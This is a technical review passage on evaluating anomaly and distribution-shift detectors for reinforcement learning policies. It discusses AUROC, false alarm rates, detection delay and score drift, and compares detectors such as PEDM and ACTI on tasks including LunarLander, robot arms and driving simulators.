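Monitor A is far more useful than monitor B where false alarms cause serious problems, even though the two have the same AUROC and B has the lower false positive rate at 95 per cent detection.

A high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, but not that a builder can easily find it (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*). The threshold that detects 95 per cent of shifted steps is computed from those steps' scores, which a builder doesn't have before deployment.

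Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of a shift to the first alarm. Its average depends on how the tester counts episodes with no alarm. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm 10 steps after the shift in two of 20 episodes and raises none in the other 18, which each continue for 334 steps after the shift. The average delay is 10 steps if only detected shifts are included, and about 302 if each miss counts as 334 steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) averages over correctly flagged failures only, and warns that a detector can get a low detection time by raising very few alarms or by raising one immediately in every run.

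Alarms raised by chance after a shift also shorten the measured detection delay. A monitor that ignores its input and raises an alarm at random on 5 per cent of steps has an average delay of 19 steps.

### When shifts are rare

Suppose one step in 1,000 is novel, and a monitor has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per step. In 100,000 steps there are 100 novel ones, of which 95 raise an alarm. The other 99,900 steps raise 999 false alarms. The precision is

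95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087

so only about 9 per cent of the alarms are correct. The monitor's AUROC and both of its rates would be the same in a test with equal numbers of novel and ordinary steps, but there 99 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

| Share of steps that are novel | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

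If one step in 1,000 is novel, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095 per cent for half the alarms to be correct.

A lasting fault makes many consecutive steps novel, but the operator needs only one alarm for all of them, so it makes more sense to count episodes than steps. If one episode in 1,000 has a fault, and the monitor raises an alarm in 95 per cent of faulty episodes and 1 per cent of ordinary ones, about 9 per cent of the episodes with an alarm have a fault. If the 1 per cent false-alarm rate applied to each step instead, and steps were independent, nearly every ordinary 500-step episode would contain a false alarm, and only about one in 1,000 of the episodes with an alarm would have a fault.

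Some researchers report the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds. Its value depends on the share of test steps that are shifted. A random detector scores about 0.5 if half the steps are shifted, and about 0.001 if one in 1,000 is.

### A benchmark on LunarLander

Mittag and colleagues published OOD-RL-Bench in July 2026 and demonstrated it with a single trained policy for LunarLander. The policy receives eight numbers (the lander's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground) and chooses one of four engine actions. The team fitted eight detectors to 30 ordinary episodes, then produced 20 test episodes of at most 500 steps for each of nine anomalies. The anomaly began a third of the way through the episode, which left up to 334 steps to detect it.

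Four of the anomalies altered the simulation while the policy was flying. The other five altered the observations from an ordinary episode after it was recorded, so the policy never reacted to the changes. In operation, a policy with a noisy sensor would also act on the noise, which could carry it into unfamiliar states and make the fault easier to detect than in the benchmark.

### Scores that drift without a shift

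Testing a detector by comparing its scores after an anomaly starts with its scores from earlier in the same episode can be misleading, because the detector may score different phases of the episode differently even when nothing is wrong. A lander, for example, is high above the ground early on and near it or standing on it later.

To measure how much detector scores drift during an episode, Mittag and colleagues took unaltered episodes and labelled the last 334 steps as shifted. Since nothing had changed, the AUROC should have been 0.5. A detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how fast neighbouring paths move apart, had an AUROC of 0.812. Five others had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. Kernel density estimation had an AUROC of 0.376, which means its scores tended to fall during an episode. Comparing steps before and after a real shift in the same episode would therefore have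 made it look worse than it was. In a later comparison by Mittag and colleagues, eight of 15 detectors appeared to detect such invented shifts.

To correct for drift, the benchmark pairs each shifted episode with a clean one that starts from the same random seed but has no anomaly. It compares the detector's scores after the anomaly begins with its scores at the same time steps in the clean episode. This lowered the Lyapunov detector's average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539, almost chance. The average for PEDM, which uses a learned dynamics model, fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. The published results for DEEDEE, the window-based detector, come from comparing steps after a disturbance with steps before it, so drift may have affected them too.

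The twins are matched by time rather than by state, so after a live fault, one lander may be hovering while its twin has already landed. The score therefore includes everything that follows from the fault, which is reasonable because an operator would want to know about that too.

Matching corrects the test, but it can't correct a deployed monitor, which has no matched run to compare against. If the monitor's scores rise late in every episode, a constant threshold will concentrate false alarms there. *FailureSpot* (2026), a failure detector for robot models, uses a threshold that varies with time for this reason.

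### Results by anomaly

The table shows which detector had the best AUROC for each anomaly, using clean twins. "Window statistics" is a detector that summarises recent observations with measures such as the mean and variance. "Density" is kernel density estimation on single states. Delays are in steps, and an episode without an alarm counts as a delay of 334.

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | Its average delay | Shortest average delay of any detector |
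|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the observations | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Observed values randomly set to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Some variables shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sudden jump in the level and spread of observations | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Observations several steps old | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 | 72.6 |
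| Engine sometimes repeats an old action | Density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Every change of state enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 | 26.9 |
| Changes enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 | 145.9 |
| Enlargement that grows over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 | 81.3 |

All the measures lead to the same conclusion for the first four anomalies, but they disagree on the rest. For example, when the engine repeats old actions, density has a high AUROC of 0.919, but a threshold that catches 95 per cent of the shifted steps would also raise an alarm on half of the ordinary ones.

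Delayed observations show the conflict most clearly, and neither PEDM nor window statistics would be much use for detecting them. PEDM had the best AUROC, 0.697, but took an average of 322.8 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm. One episode with an alarm after 110 steps and 19 with no alarm would give exactly this average. Window statistics took only 72.6 steps, but their AUROC was 0.533. This is close to chance, so many of their alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after the observation delay began. Random alarms on 1.3 per cent of steps would have been about as fast.

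PEDM's slowness comes largely from its threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set at the highest score in held-out ordinary data. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile, so the delays are not directly comparable. In the team's later comparison, which covered other tasks and a different mix of anomalies, PEDM used the 95th percentile and its delay averaged 12.5 steps.

Results also depend on the size of the anomaly. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927, the figure in the table, when every change of state was multiplied by 2.2. It fell to 0.826 with a factor of 1.6 and to 0.608 with a factor of 1.15. Someone who chooses the size after seeing the results can make almost any detector look good or bad. For the later comparison, the team fixed the sizes before testing any detector.

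Averaged over all nine anomalies, the detectors rank as follows.

| Detector | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Window statistics | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Density | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Disagreement between several dynamics models | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder (error in reconstructing the input) | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
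| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

Mahalanobis distance and density are the closest to region-based monitors, since a threshold on either one marks out a familiar region. Both did well when the anomaly moved the lander's observations somewhere new, with respective AUROCs of 0.981 and 0.997 for the sudden jump, and 0.889 and 0.919 for the repeated engine actions. The autoencoder is less similar to a region-based monitor, since its familiar region is whatever it can reconstruct well.

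The benchmark did not include grids, hash codes, Voronoi cells or tree leaves with visit counts. It also left out nearest-neighbour distance, MDX's separate Gaussian for each action, activation patterns, boxes around neuron values, and groups of similar action values, so its results are not direct evidence of how any of these methods would perform. The results also come from one policy on one task with 20 episodes per anomaly, so findings such as the small gap between density and disagreement may not hold elsewhere.

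### Labels for steps that did not change

OOD-RL-Bench labels every step after the start of an anomaly as shifted, including steps that the anomaly leaves alone. This matters most for the fault that enlarges changes of state only when the main engine fires. Suppose the engine fires on 20 per cent of steps. A detector that gave all of these steps higher scores than any clean step, and did no better than chance on the rest, would have an AUROC of

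0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

even though it recognised every altered transition. PEDM's 0.636 for this anomaly may therefore reflect the labels as well as the detector. The growing enlargement has a similar problem, because the first steps labelled as shifted are almost the same as ordinary ones.

For *FailureSpot*, researchers marked the step where each robot run began to go wrong and, if the robot recovered and finished the task, the step where it recovered. This takes much more work than recording when a simulator switched on a fault.

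### Tuning on the shift in the test

A monitor can look reliable because its builder tuned it on the same kind of shift that the test contains. Dang and colleagues designed an experiment to measure this effect on image classifiers. They combined three datasets, two networks and four monitoring methods, one of which puts boxes around neuron values, and set each monitor's threshold using four different collections of images:

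- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the threat in the test
- ordinary images and examples of eight other threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

The threats include new kinds of object, blurred or brightened images, and images altered to fool the classifier. Only the first and third collections reflect the situation of a builder who doesn't know which threats to expect. Dang and colleagues note that a builder who had examples of a threat in advance would normally add them to the classifier's training data.

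Choosing the threshold that maximised the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also caused problems. In 116 of 864 experiments, the chosen threshold rejected every test image. This can happen when errors dominate the tuning data. If 90 per cent of the images are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.95. The attempted fixes were balancing the data and replacing F1 with a measure that takes correct acceptances into account.

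Once a benchmark's anomalies are public, researchers can gradually adapt new detectors to them, so Mittag and colleagues recommend testing on kinds of anomaly that were held back.

### Is a harmless novelty a false alarm?

Researchers disagree about what a monitor should detect. In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley (2022) define unfamiliar states as unsafe. They trained a policy to play a version of Breakout on a black background, then tested it on grey ones. Their monitor trains one network to imitate a second network whose random weights stay fixed, and treats a large imitation error as a sign of an unfamiliar state. On a background of grey level 15, which is only slightly lighter than black, the monitor would have switched the policy off at step 50. By their definition this alarm is correct, even if the policy could have played just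 as well on dark grey.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor exists to catch errors. They therefore count an alarm on a novel image that the network classifies correctly as a false alarm, and silence on a familiar-looking image that the network misclassifies as a miss. They also argue that nobody can say exactly where novelty begins. When they brightened photographs in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9, with no obvious point at which the images became novel.

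These accuracies show how far apart the two standards can be. Take a test with equal numbers of original photographs and photographs at the first level of brightening. A perfect novelty detector rejects all the brightened ones and accepts all the originals. But the network classifies 80.4 per cent of the rejected images correctly, so as an error detector the monitor has a precision of only 19.6 per cent. It also misses the errors on original images, which leaves it with a recall of

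19.6 / (19.6 + 6.3) ≈ 76 per cent

The runway detector in fog is a more extreme case. In the thickest fog, at most 31 per cent of the alarms from Dario and colleagues' novelty monitor can have coincided with a detector error, although all of them correctly signalled fog.

Research on predictive models has moved towards Guérin's position. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises shift detectors for raising alarms about harmless shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests directly whether the model's average loss has risen too far above its normal level.

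This standard is harder to apply to a policy because single actions, unlike photographs, seldom have a correct label. The tester needs to know what would have happened later, both with and without an intervention.

### Alarms in time to prevent an accident

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) replayed episodes in a simulator, where their policy controlled a robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. They take the view that a monitor should not intervene if the policy can still do the task as before. They ran 100 episodes under normal conditions and 100 under each of five changes, and counted an accident whenever the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

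Each episode that ended in an accident was replayed from the same starting conditions, with the arm stopped one step before the accident, then two, and so on, until stopping prevented it. An alarm counted as timely only if it came by that step. On average, the arm had to stop between 10 and 20 steps before the accident, depending on the change.

The tests covered PEDM, a network that predicts several steps ahead, and a detector that measures the distance to the nearest recorded state. The table shows results for the nearest-state detector, which works like a region-based monitor. Each detector's threshold was the 99th percentile of its scores in ordinary episodes.

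| Change | Successful episodes | Accidents | Preventable by stopping | AUROC for the change | Accidents with a timely alarm | Accident-free episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 83% | 100% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 | 0.76 | 10% | 40% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 0.97 | 58% | 97% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 11 | 0.83 | 92% | 86% |
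| Box moving at a constant speed | 44 | 68 | 27 | 0.95 | 18% | 100% |

The three detectors had nearly equal average AUROCs, 0.89 or 0.90, when scored by novelty. They differed more when scored by timely alarms, where PEDM averaged 65 per cent, the predicting network 55 and the nearest-state detector 52. All three also raised alarms in more than 80 per cent of accident-free episodes on average.

A detector with a high AUROC can still fail to give timely warning of most accidents. In the moving-box test, the nearest-state detector scored 0.95 but gave timely warning of only 18 per cent of accidents. The percentages match counts out of all 68 accidents, including those that stopping the arm could not prevent, so even a perfect monitor could have reached only 40 per cent (27 of 68). A better fallback than freezing the arm would raise that limit without any change to the monitor.

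All the alarms in the last column were correct by the novelty standard, because the environments had changed, but false by the accident standard.

Counting every alarm in an accident-free episode as false is too harsh, because how an episode ends depends partly on chance. With the large box, more than half of the episodes led to an accident, so stopping the arm was sensible even in those where the box didn't fall. It would be fairer to weigh the risk of an accident against the harm done by stopping. If an accident is five times as bad as a stop, and stopping prevents it, an alarm is justified whenever the chance of an accident is above 20 per cent. By this rule, alarms are justified for four of the five changes. The exception is the box near the edge, where only 12 per cent of episodes had an accident.

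Ranking the shifts by lost reward would give yet another order. The robot loses one point for each step in which the box is not at its target, and it averaged −7.0 under normal conditions. The average fell to −19.4 with the heavy box and −20.2 with the box near the edge. These losses are almost the same, but the heavy box caused two and a half times as many accidents. The number of successes is not a reliable measure of safety either. With the heavy box, 82 episodes succeeded and 30 had an accident, so in at least 12 the robot dropped the box and still finished the task.

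A score based on harm applies only to one combination of policy, fallback and set of changes, so retraining the policy can turn correct alarms into false ones even if the monitor stays the same. Replays also require a simulator that can restore the starting conditions exactly. Novelty labels don't depend on the policy or fallback and don't require replays, and they suit a builder who wants to know whether the monitor detects change. But an operator deciding whether to stop a robot needs to know how often alarms come in time and how often they stop runs that would have ended well.

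## Unfamiliar inputs that raise no alarm

A builder can prevent some misses by adjusting the regions, for example by giving unbounded Voronoi cells a maximum radius or raising an alarm in the empty corners of boxes. Other misses occur however small the regions are. The monitor may receive the same numbers whether or not the environment has changed, or its record may mark a state as familiar even though the policy acts badly there.

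### Features that discard the change

If a feature is the sum x₁ + x₂, the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 0) both give 2, so no division of the feature's range can separate them. A policy's features are more complicated, but they also discard most of the input.

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, Gardille and Ahmad (2023) trained an emergency braking policy in clear midday weather in CARLA, a driving simulator. One network estimated the distance to an obstacle from camera images, and the policy used this estimate and the car's speed to choose between braking and accelerating. In heavy rain at sunset, the network overestimated the distance and the car sometimes hit the obstacle. A monitor that checked only speed and estimated distance could easily have missed the error, because an estimate of 30 metres is ordinary even when the obstacle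 is 25 metres away.

One response is to monitor the image as well as the features. Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues (2018), in *YASENN*, fit a decision tree to every layer of a classifier except the last, starting with the raw input, and join the leaf numbers into a code. They built the method to explain classifiers but also suggest it for rough anomaly detection, since an input whose code never occurred in training may be anomalous. They warn that an input with a common code can also be an anomaly. The trees are trained to reproduce the network's output, so they are unlikely to split on a change that the network ignores. Measurements chosen without regard to the network, such as the brightness and entropy in the runway monitor, avoid this problem, but they also cause alarms for harmless changes.

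The other approach is to check successive readings against each other. At 10 metres per second, the car gets 1 metre closer to the obstacle in each step of a tenth of a second. If the network overestimates every distance by 20 per cent, its reading falls by 1.2 metres per step, which doesn't match the car's speed. Gardille and Ahmad's detector, which checks transitions between steps, reached an AUROC of 0.93 in the rain. But if every reading were exactly 5 metres too long, the readings would still fall by 1 metre per step, so checking transitions wouldn't reveal the error.

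### Different states with the same observation

A warehouse vehicle may have sensors for its position and speed but not for its load. It takes longer to brake when carrying half a tonne, but at any given position and speed its observation is the same as when it is empty. A monitor built on observations must therefore put both cases in the same region.

A history of observations and actions helps once an action has exposed the difference. When the loaded vehicle brakes, its speed falls more slowly than usual. Before it brakes, the history contains no evidence of the load, and if the monitor first detects the load during hard braking, that may be too late. A load sensor would solve the problem even if only the monitor used it.

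Gardille and Ahmad had to add earlier distances, speeds and actions to the state for a similar reason. CARLA takes time to turn a command to accelerate into actual acceleration, so the same speed and distance can lead to different next states depending on earlier commands. Adding this history makes regions harder to fill, because three successive readings of speed and distance give a grid six variables instead of two.

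### Changes that leave every state ordinary

A fault can also change how the environment responds to actions without taking the policy into any new states. For example, a policy might control a valve that is either open or closed. At every step, it tells the valve to stay as it is with 90 per cent probability and to switch with 10 per cent probability. Then a technician connects the actuator the wrong way round, so that "stay" makes the valve switch and "switch" leaves it as it is.

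The valve now switches on nine steps out of ten instead of one, but it still spends half its time open. To see why, let p be the share of steps on which it is open and q the chance that it switches. In the long run it closes as often as it opens, so

p · q = (1 − p) · q

and p is ½ for any q above zero.

| Event | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The valve is open | 50% | 50% |
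| The valve is open and the command is "stay" | 45% | 45% |
| The valve goes from open to closed | 5% | 45% |
| The valve is open, the command is "stay", and the valve closes | 0% | 45% |

A monitor that records how often states or state-action pairs occur cannot detect this fault, because neither set of frequencies changes. The fault also reduces the standard deviation of the number of open steps over 100 steps from about 15 to about 2, so a test for unusual visit frequencies becomes less likely to raise an alarm.

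A monitor that records each state with the next one finds only familiar pairs, but it could detect the change in their frequencies. For example, it could multiply its wealth by 9 whenever the valve switches and by 1/9 whenever it doesn't. This bet is fair before the fault, because 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1, and three switches in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 729. A monitor whose regions combine the state, the action and the next state doesn't need this test, because it raises an alarm at the first step after the fault, when the valve fails to follow a command for the first time.

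Real policies can hide a fault by correcting for it. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, changed body masses, actions or external forces partway through episodes of four simulated tasks. In Cartpole, even severe changes reduced the policy's reward by only 2 per cent, because the policy compensated for them and stayed in states that were common in training. The table shows AUROCs for the severe changes.

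| Detector | What it compares | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | State | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbours | State | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours | State, action and next state | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PEDM | Next state with its prediction | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The Cartpole scores below 0.5 are partly due to score drift, since the test compared steps within an episode and each episode began with rarely visited states. In HalfCheetah, where the policy lost 15 per cent of its reward, nearest neighbours on states alone did almost as well as PEDM. State-based monitors therefore perform worst on the faults that the policy compensates for best. Missed faults of this kind may do little harm at first, but they can leave the policy less able to correct the next one.

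When every observation is delayed by the same number of steps, the individual observations and the changes between consecutive ones still look normal. Only the pairing of observations with actions is wrong, so a monitor must include the actions to detect the delay.

### Regions over transitions

When states and actions are discrete, a monitor can list the transitions it has recorded. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built such a monitor for an agent that defends a simulated computer network. Parts of the agent were trained with reinforcement learning, and a behaviour tree determines when each part acts. The team built the tree with genetic programming, an automatic search that varies candidate programs and keeps the best. The agent chooses among 145 actions and observes 52 bits that describe the machines,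 but it does not observe the attacker's actions.

They recorded 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each of two attackers: Meander, which takes over the network part by part, and B_line, which heads straight for the most important server. For each state and action, they recorded which next states occurred and how often. The monitor raises an alarm if a transition is missing from the record or its probability is no higher than a threshold ρ. Although 52 bits allow about 4.5 quadrillion states, the agent reached only a small subset, so the record stayed manageable.

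The table shows how many of 1,000 new episodes against the same attacker contained an alarm. Every alarm was false, since nothing had changed.

| Threshold ρ | Meander | B_line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The sudden increase suggests that ρ was a threshold on a transition's share of the million recorded steps. In that case, 0.00001 corresponds to ten occurrences, and almost every episode contains some transition rarer than that. A threshold on the probability of the next state given the current state and action would be more suitable, because a transition would not fall below it merely for starting from a rare state. Samaddar and colleagues used ρ = 0 for the rest of their tests.

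The monitor reportedly raised an alarm one step after the attacker changed from Meander to B_line mid-episode. If the agent then restored the affected machine and switched to its policy for B_line, each episode had zero to two unfamiliar transitions. The episodes with none either contained a missed switch or ended before the switch had any effect.

Regions over transitions are less useful when states are continuous. A car that normally travels a tenth of a cell per step stays in its cell nine steps out of ten. If stronger acceleration makes it travel 0.11 of a cell, it crosses into the next cell slightly more often, but the monitor has already recorded both outcomes, so it raises no alarm. Smaller cells would reveal the difference sooner, but the monitor would need many more of them for each state, action and next state.

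### Models that predict the next state

A detector can use a learned dynamics model to predict the next state and then measure the error, which requires no cells. PEDM, the detector in Haider and colleagues' table, consists of five neural networks trained on different random samples of the same recorded transitions. For each state and action, every network predicts a mean and variance for each variable of the next state. PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network and compares all 1,000 with the actual next state. Its score is the smallest mean squared difference, so a transition counts as familiar if even one prediction is close.

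Disagreement among several networks is not necessarily a good alarm signal. When Haider and colleagues used the variance of the networks' predictions as the score, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.49 in Cartpole and from 0.89 to 0.48 in Reacher. They suspect that the networks often make the same confident mistake in anomalous states. Disagreement also misses faults like the reversed valve. The state and action are familiar, so the networks make similar predictions, and their disagreement does not depend on the actual outcome.

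Small changes require evidence from many steps. Gardille and Ahmad subtract the actual next state from the predicted one, average this error over the last T steps and compute

τ = mean error / (σ / √T)

where σ is the usual size of the error, estimated by a second network because it varies with the situation. With an average error of 0.2σ, τ is 0.2 after one step and 1.4 after 50. They increased the car's acceleration by 10 per cent, which was enough to cause some collisions, and detected the change with an AUROC of 0.82. They consider the test meaningful only after more than 50 steps, or five seconds. At 10 metres per second the car covers 50 metres in that time, so the test suits a lasting fault better than an obstacle that is already close.

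### Fifteen detectors on six tasks

In a larger comparison covering both kinds of detector, Mittag and colleagues tested 15 detectors on LunarLander, Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed arm), three simulated walking or running robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a small version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each task and fitted the detectors separately to each policy, using 30 ordinary episodes. They ran the tests on their benchmark framework, OOD-RL-Bench, and used its clean twins.

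Before testing any detector, the team set five levels of severity for each anomaly in each task. The levels correspond to about 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the anomaly's largest possible effect in that task, measured with one pilot policy. Of the 54 combinations of task and anomaly, 15 failed this step, for example because a higher setting had a smaller effect or made the simulation unstable. Only four anomalies passed in all six tasks: noise in the observations, values randomly set to zero, a sudden jump in the observations, and a stuck actuator.

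The team's own detector, ACTI, has a forward model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reverse model that predicts the current state from the next state and action. It compares how well the two models fit each transition, measures how far the result is from its usual value at that time step, and averages this distance over 20 steps. One variant leaves out the actions. Another, called occupancy, computes the Mahalanobis distance of the state and action together and ignores transitions.

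The table gives averages over the four shared anomalies and all five levels, with times in microseconds per step.

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | Delay in steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Transition | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| ACTI plus occupancy | Transition, state and action | 0.957 | 13.0% | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| ACTI without actions | State and next state | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 | 1.7 |
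| PEDM | Transition | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 |
| Error of a single dynamics model | Transition | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | Window of states | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 | 18,439 |
| DEXTER plus cumulative sum | Window of states | 0.900 | 28.5% | 131.8 | 18,439 |
| Window statistics | Window of states | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 | 14 |
| Disagreement between dynamics models | State and action | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 | 2.9 |
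| Occupancy | State and action | 0.862 | 35.0% | 59.9 | 0.3 |
| Autoencoder | State | 0.861 | 32.9% | 30.7 | 0.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | State | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| Cumulative sum | State, added up over time | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 | 2.6 |
| Density | State | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 | 38 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Window of states | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 | 15 |

Mahalanobis distance and density were well above chance here because three of the four anomalies alter the observations directly. Transition-based detectors still did better, especially on weak anomalies. At the lowest anomaly level, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.923 and PEDM had 0.827.

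The delays are less impressive than they look, because nearly all the detectors raised false alarms on about 5 per cent of ordinary steps, and random alarms at that rate would have an average delay of 19 steps.

The single-task results are more relevant to faults that leave each state ordinary. Fifteen more combinations passed the severity check in their own task. Five of these shuffled some variables in time, and the table shows the AUROCs for the other ten.

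| Task and anomaly | Mahalanobis distance | Density | ACTI without actions | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, changes of state enlarged | 0.545 | 0.602 | 0.803 | 0.790 |
| LunarLander, enlargement that grows slowly | 0.533 | 0.556 | 0.720 | 0.729 |
| LunarLander, delayed observations | 0.504 | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.733 |
| Acrobot, changes of state enlarged | 0.537 | 0.554 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
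| Acrobot, enlargement that grows slowly | 0.522 | 0.536 | 0.879 | 0.894 |
| Acrobot, weaker effect of one action | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Breakout, changes of state enlarged | 0.835 | 0.784 | 0.890 | 0.727 |
| Breakout, enlargement that grows slowly | 0.769 | 0.721 | 0.809 | 0.667 |
| Breakout, delayed observations | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.662 | 0.540 |
| Breakout, weaker effect of one action | 0.419 | 0.444 | 0.897 | 0.600 |

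In eight of the ten rows, Mahalanobis distance and density scored between 0.42 and 0.60, so they were of little or no use. The exceptions are the enlarged changes in Breakout, which probably produced unfamiliar observations. Both detectors beat PEDM on the version where the change grows slowly.

Actions helped ACTI detect delayed observations in LunarLander. It scored 0.517 without them, practically chance, and about 0.68 with them. PEDM, which also uses the action, scored 0.733. In Breakout, actions raised ACTI's score only from 0.662 to 0.680, so something in the sequence of states must have revealed the delay.

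There is the least evidence about the faults that state-based monitors are most likely to miss, which are enlarged changes of state and delayed observations. Enlarged changes of state passed the severity check only in LunarLander, Acrobot and Breakout, and delayed observations passed only in LunarLander and Breakout. Neither fault had a usable test on any of the three robots.

Mittag and colleagues also found that ACTI's reverse model was unnecessary. A version with only the forward model had practically the same AUROC and raised alarms two steps sooner, so they recommend that version. Most of the benefit came from calibration and smoothing. At the middle level of severity, calibrating each score against its usual value at the same time step shortened the delay by about 16 steps. Smoothing the scores by averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the delay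 from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. A region-based monitor could apply both techniques to its own scores.

A transition model misses unfamiliar states where transitions are still predictable, and adding occupancy to ACTI was meant to detect them. The addition brought no improvement, but all four shared anomalies also disturb the transitions, so they hardly tested this case.

For most uses, DEXTER is the only detector that is too slow. A robot that acts 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds per step, while DEXTER took 4 to 117 milliseconds, depending on the task. PEDM took less than 1.3 milliseconds in every task. These times are averages over whole recorded episodes, so scoring a single live step could take longer.

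### Whether a guarantee can cover misses

Prashant and colleagues (2025) combine a transition model with conformal calibration and claim a guaranteed detection rate. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Train five conditional autoencoders on ordinary transitions. Each compresses the next state and rebuilds it, with the current state as an additional input.
2. Run the policy for M more ordinary steps, and sort the 5M reconstruction errors from smallest to largest.
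3. Choose δ between 0 and 1, and use the error at position δ × 5M as the threshold.
4. In operation, raise an alarm if none of the five errors is below the threshold.

They state that this guarantees the detector a true positive rate of 1 − δ, meaning it catches at least that share of out-of-distribution transitions. But the calibration uses only ordinary transitions, so it can determine only how often those raise an alarm.

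With one autoencoder and δ = 5 per cent, the threshold lies below 95 per cent of the ordinary errors, so the detector raises a false alarm on 95 per cent of ordinary steps. It also catches at least 95 per cent of shifted steps if their errors tend to be at least as large as ordinary ones, but so would a monitor that raised alarms at random on 95 per cent of steps. With five autoencoders, the detector raises an alarm only if all five errors reach the threshold. This reduces the false alarm rate to about 77 per cent if the errors are independent, but it also lowers the detection rate for shifts with ordinary-looking errors, so the guarantee fails even for those shifts. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate, and say that using several autoencoders reduces the false alarm rate.

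A shift can also make the errors smaller. If a fault freezes a robot in a position that the autoencoders reconstruct almost perfectly, all five errors fall below the threshold and the detector never raises an alarm.

The rule may be reversed. In their introduction to conformal prediction, Prashant and colleagues use a score that is high for familiar data and accept everything above a low quantile. Reconstruction error is low for familiar data, so the equivalent rule would accept everything below a high quantile. For a single autoencoder and exchangeable data, that would limit false alarms to δ but would still not limit misses.

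Calibration on ordinary data alone cannot guarantee that a monitor will detect every possible shift at a rate higher than its false alarm rate. Some shifts, like the reversed valve for a monitor that records only states, change nothing the monitor measures, so it raises alarms at the same rate as before. A useful limit on misses requires examples of shifted data or an assumption about how much the shift changes the score, and it applies only to shifts that resemble the examples or satisfy the assumption.

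The detector may still be useful without its guarantee. Prashant and colleagues tested it on LunarLander, Ant, Pendulum and Cartpole with random changes to the actions or to properties such as gravity and mass. The detector's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81, while PEDM's was between 0.65 and 0.80. Since the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, these results don't test the guarantee. Some of the randomly chosen values may have been close to the training values, in which case even a good detector could not have scored near 1.

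### States the policy never learned to handle

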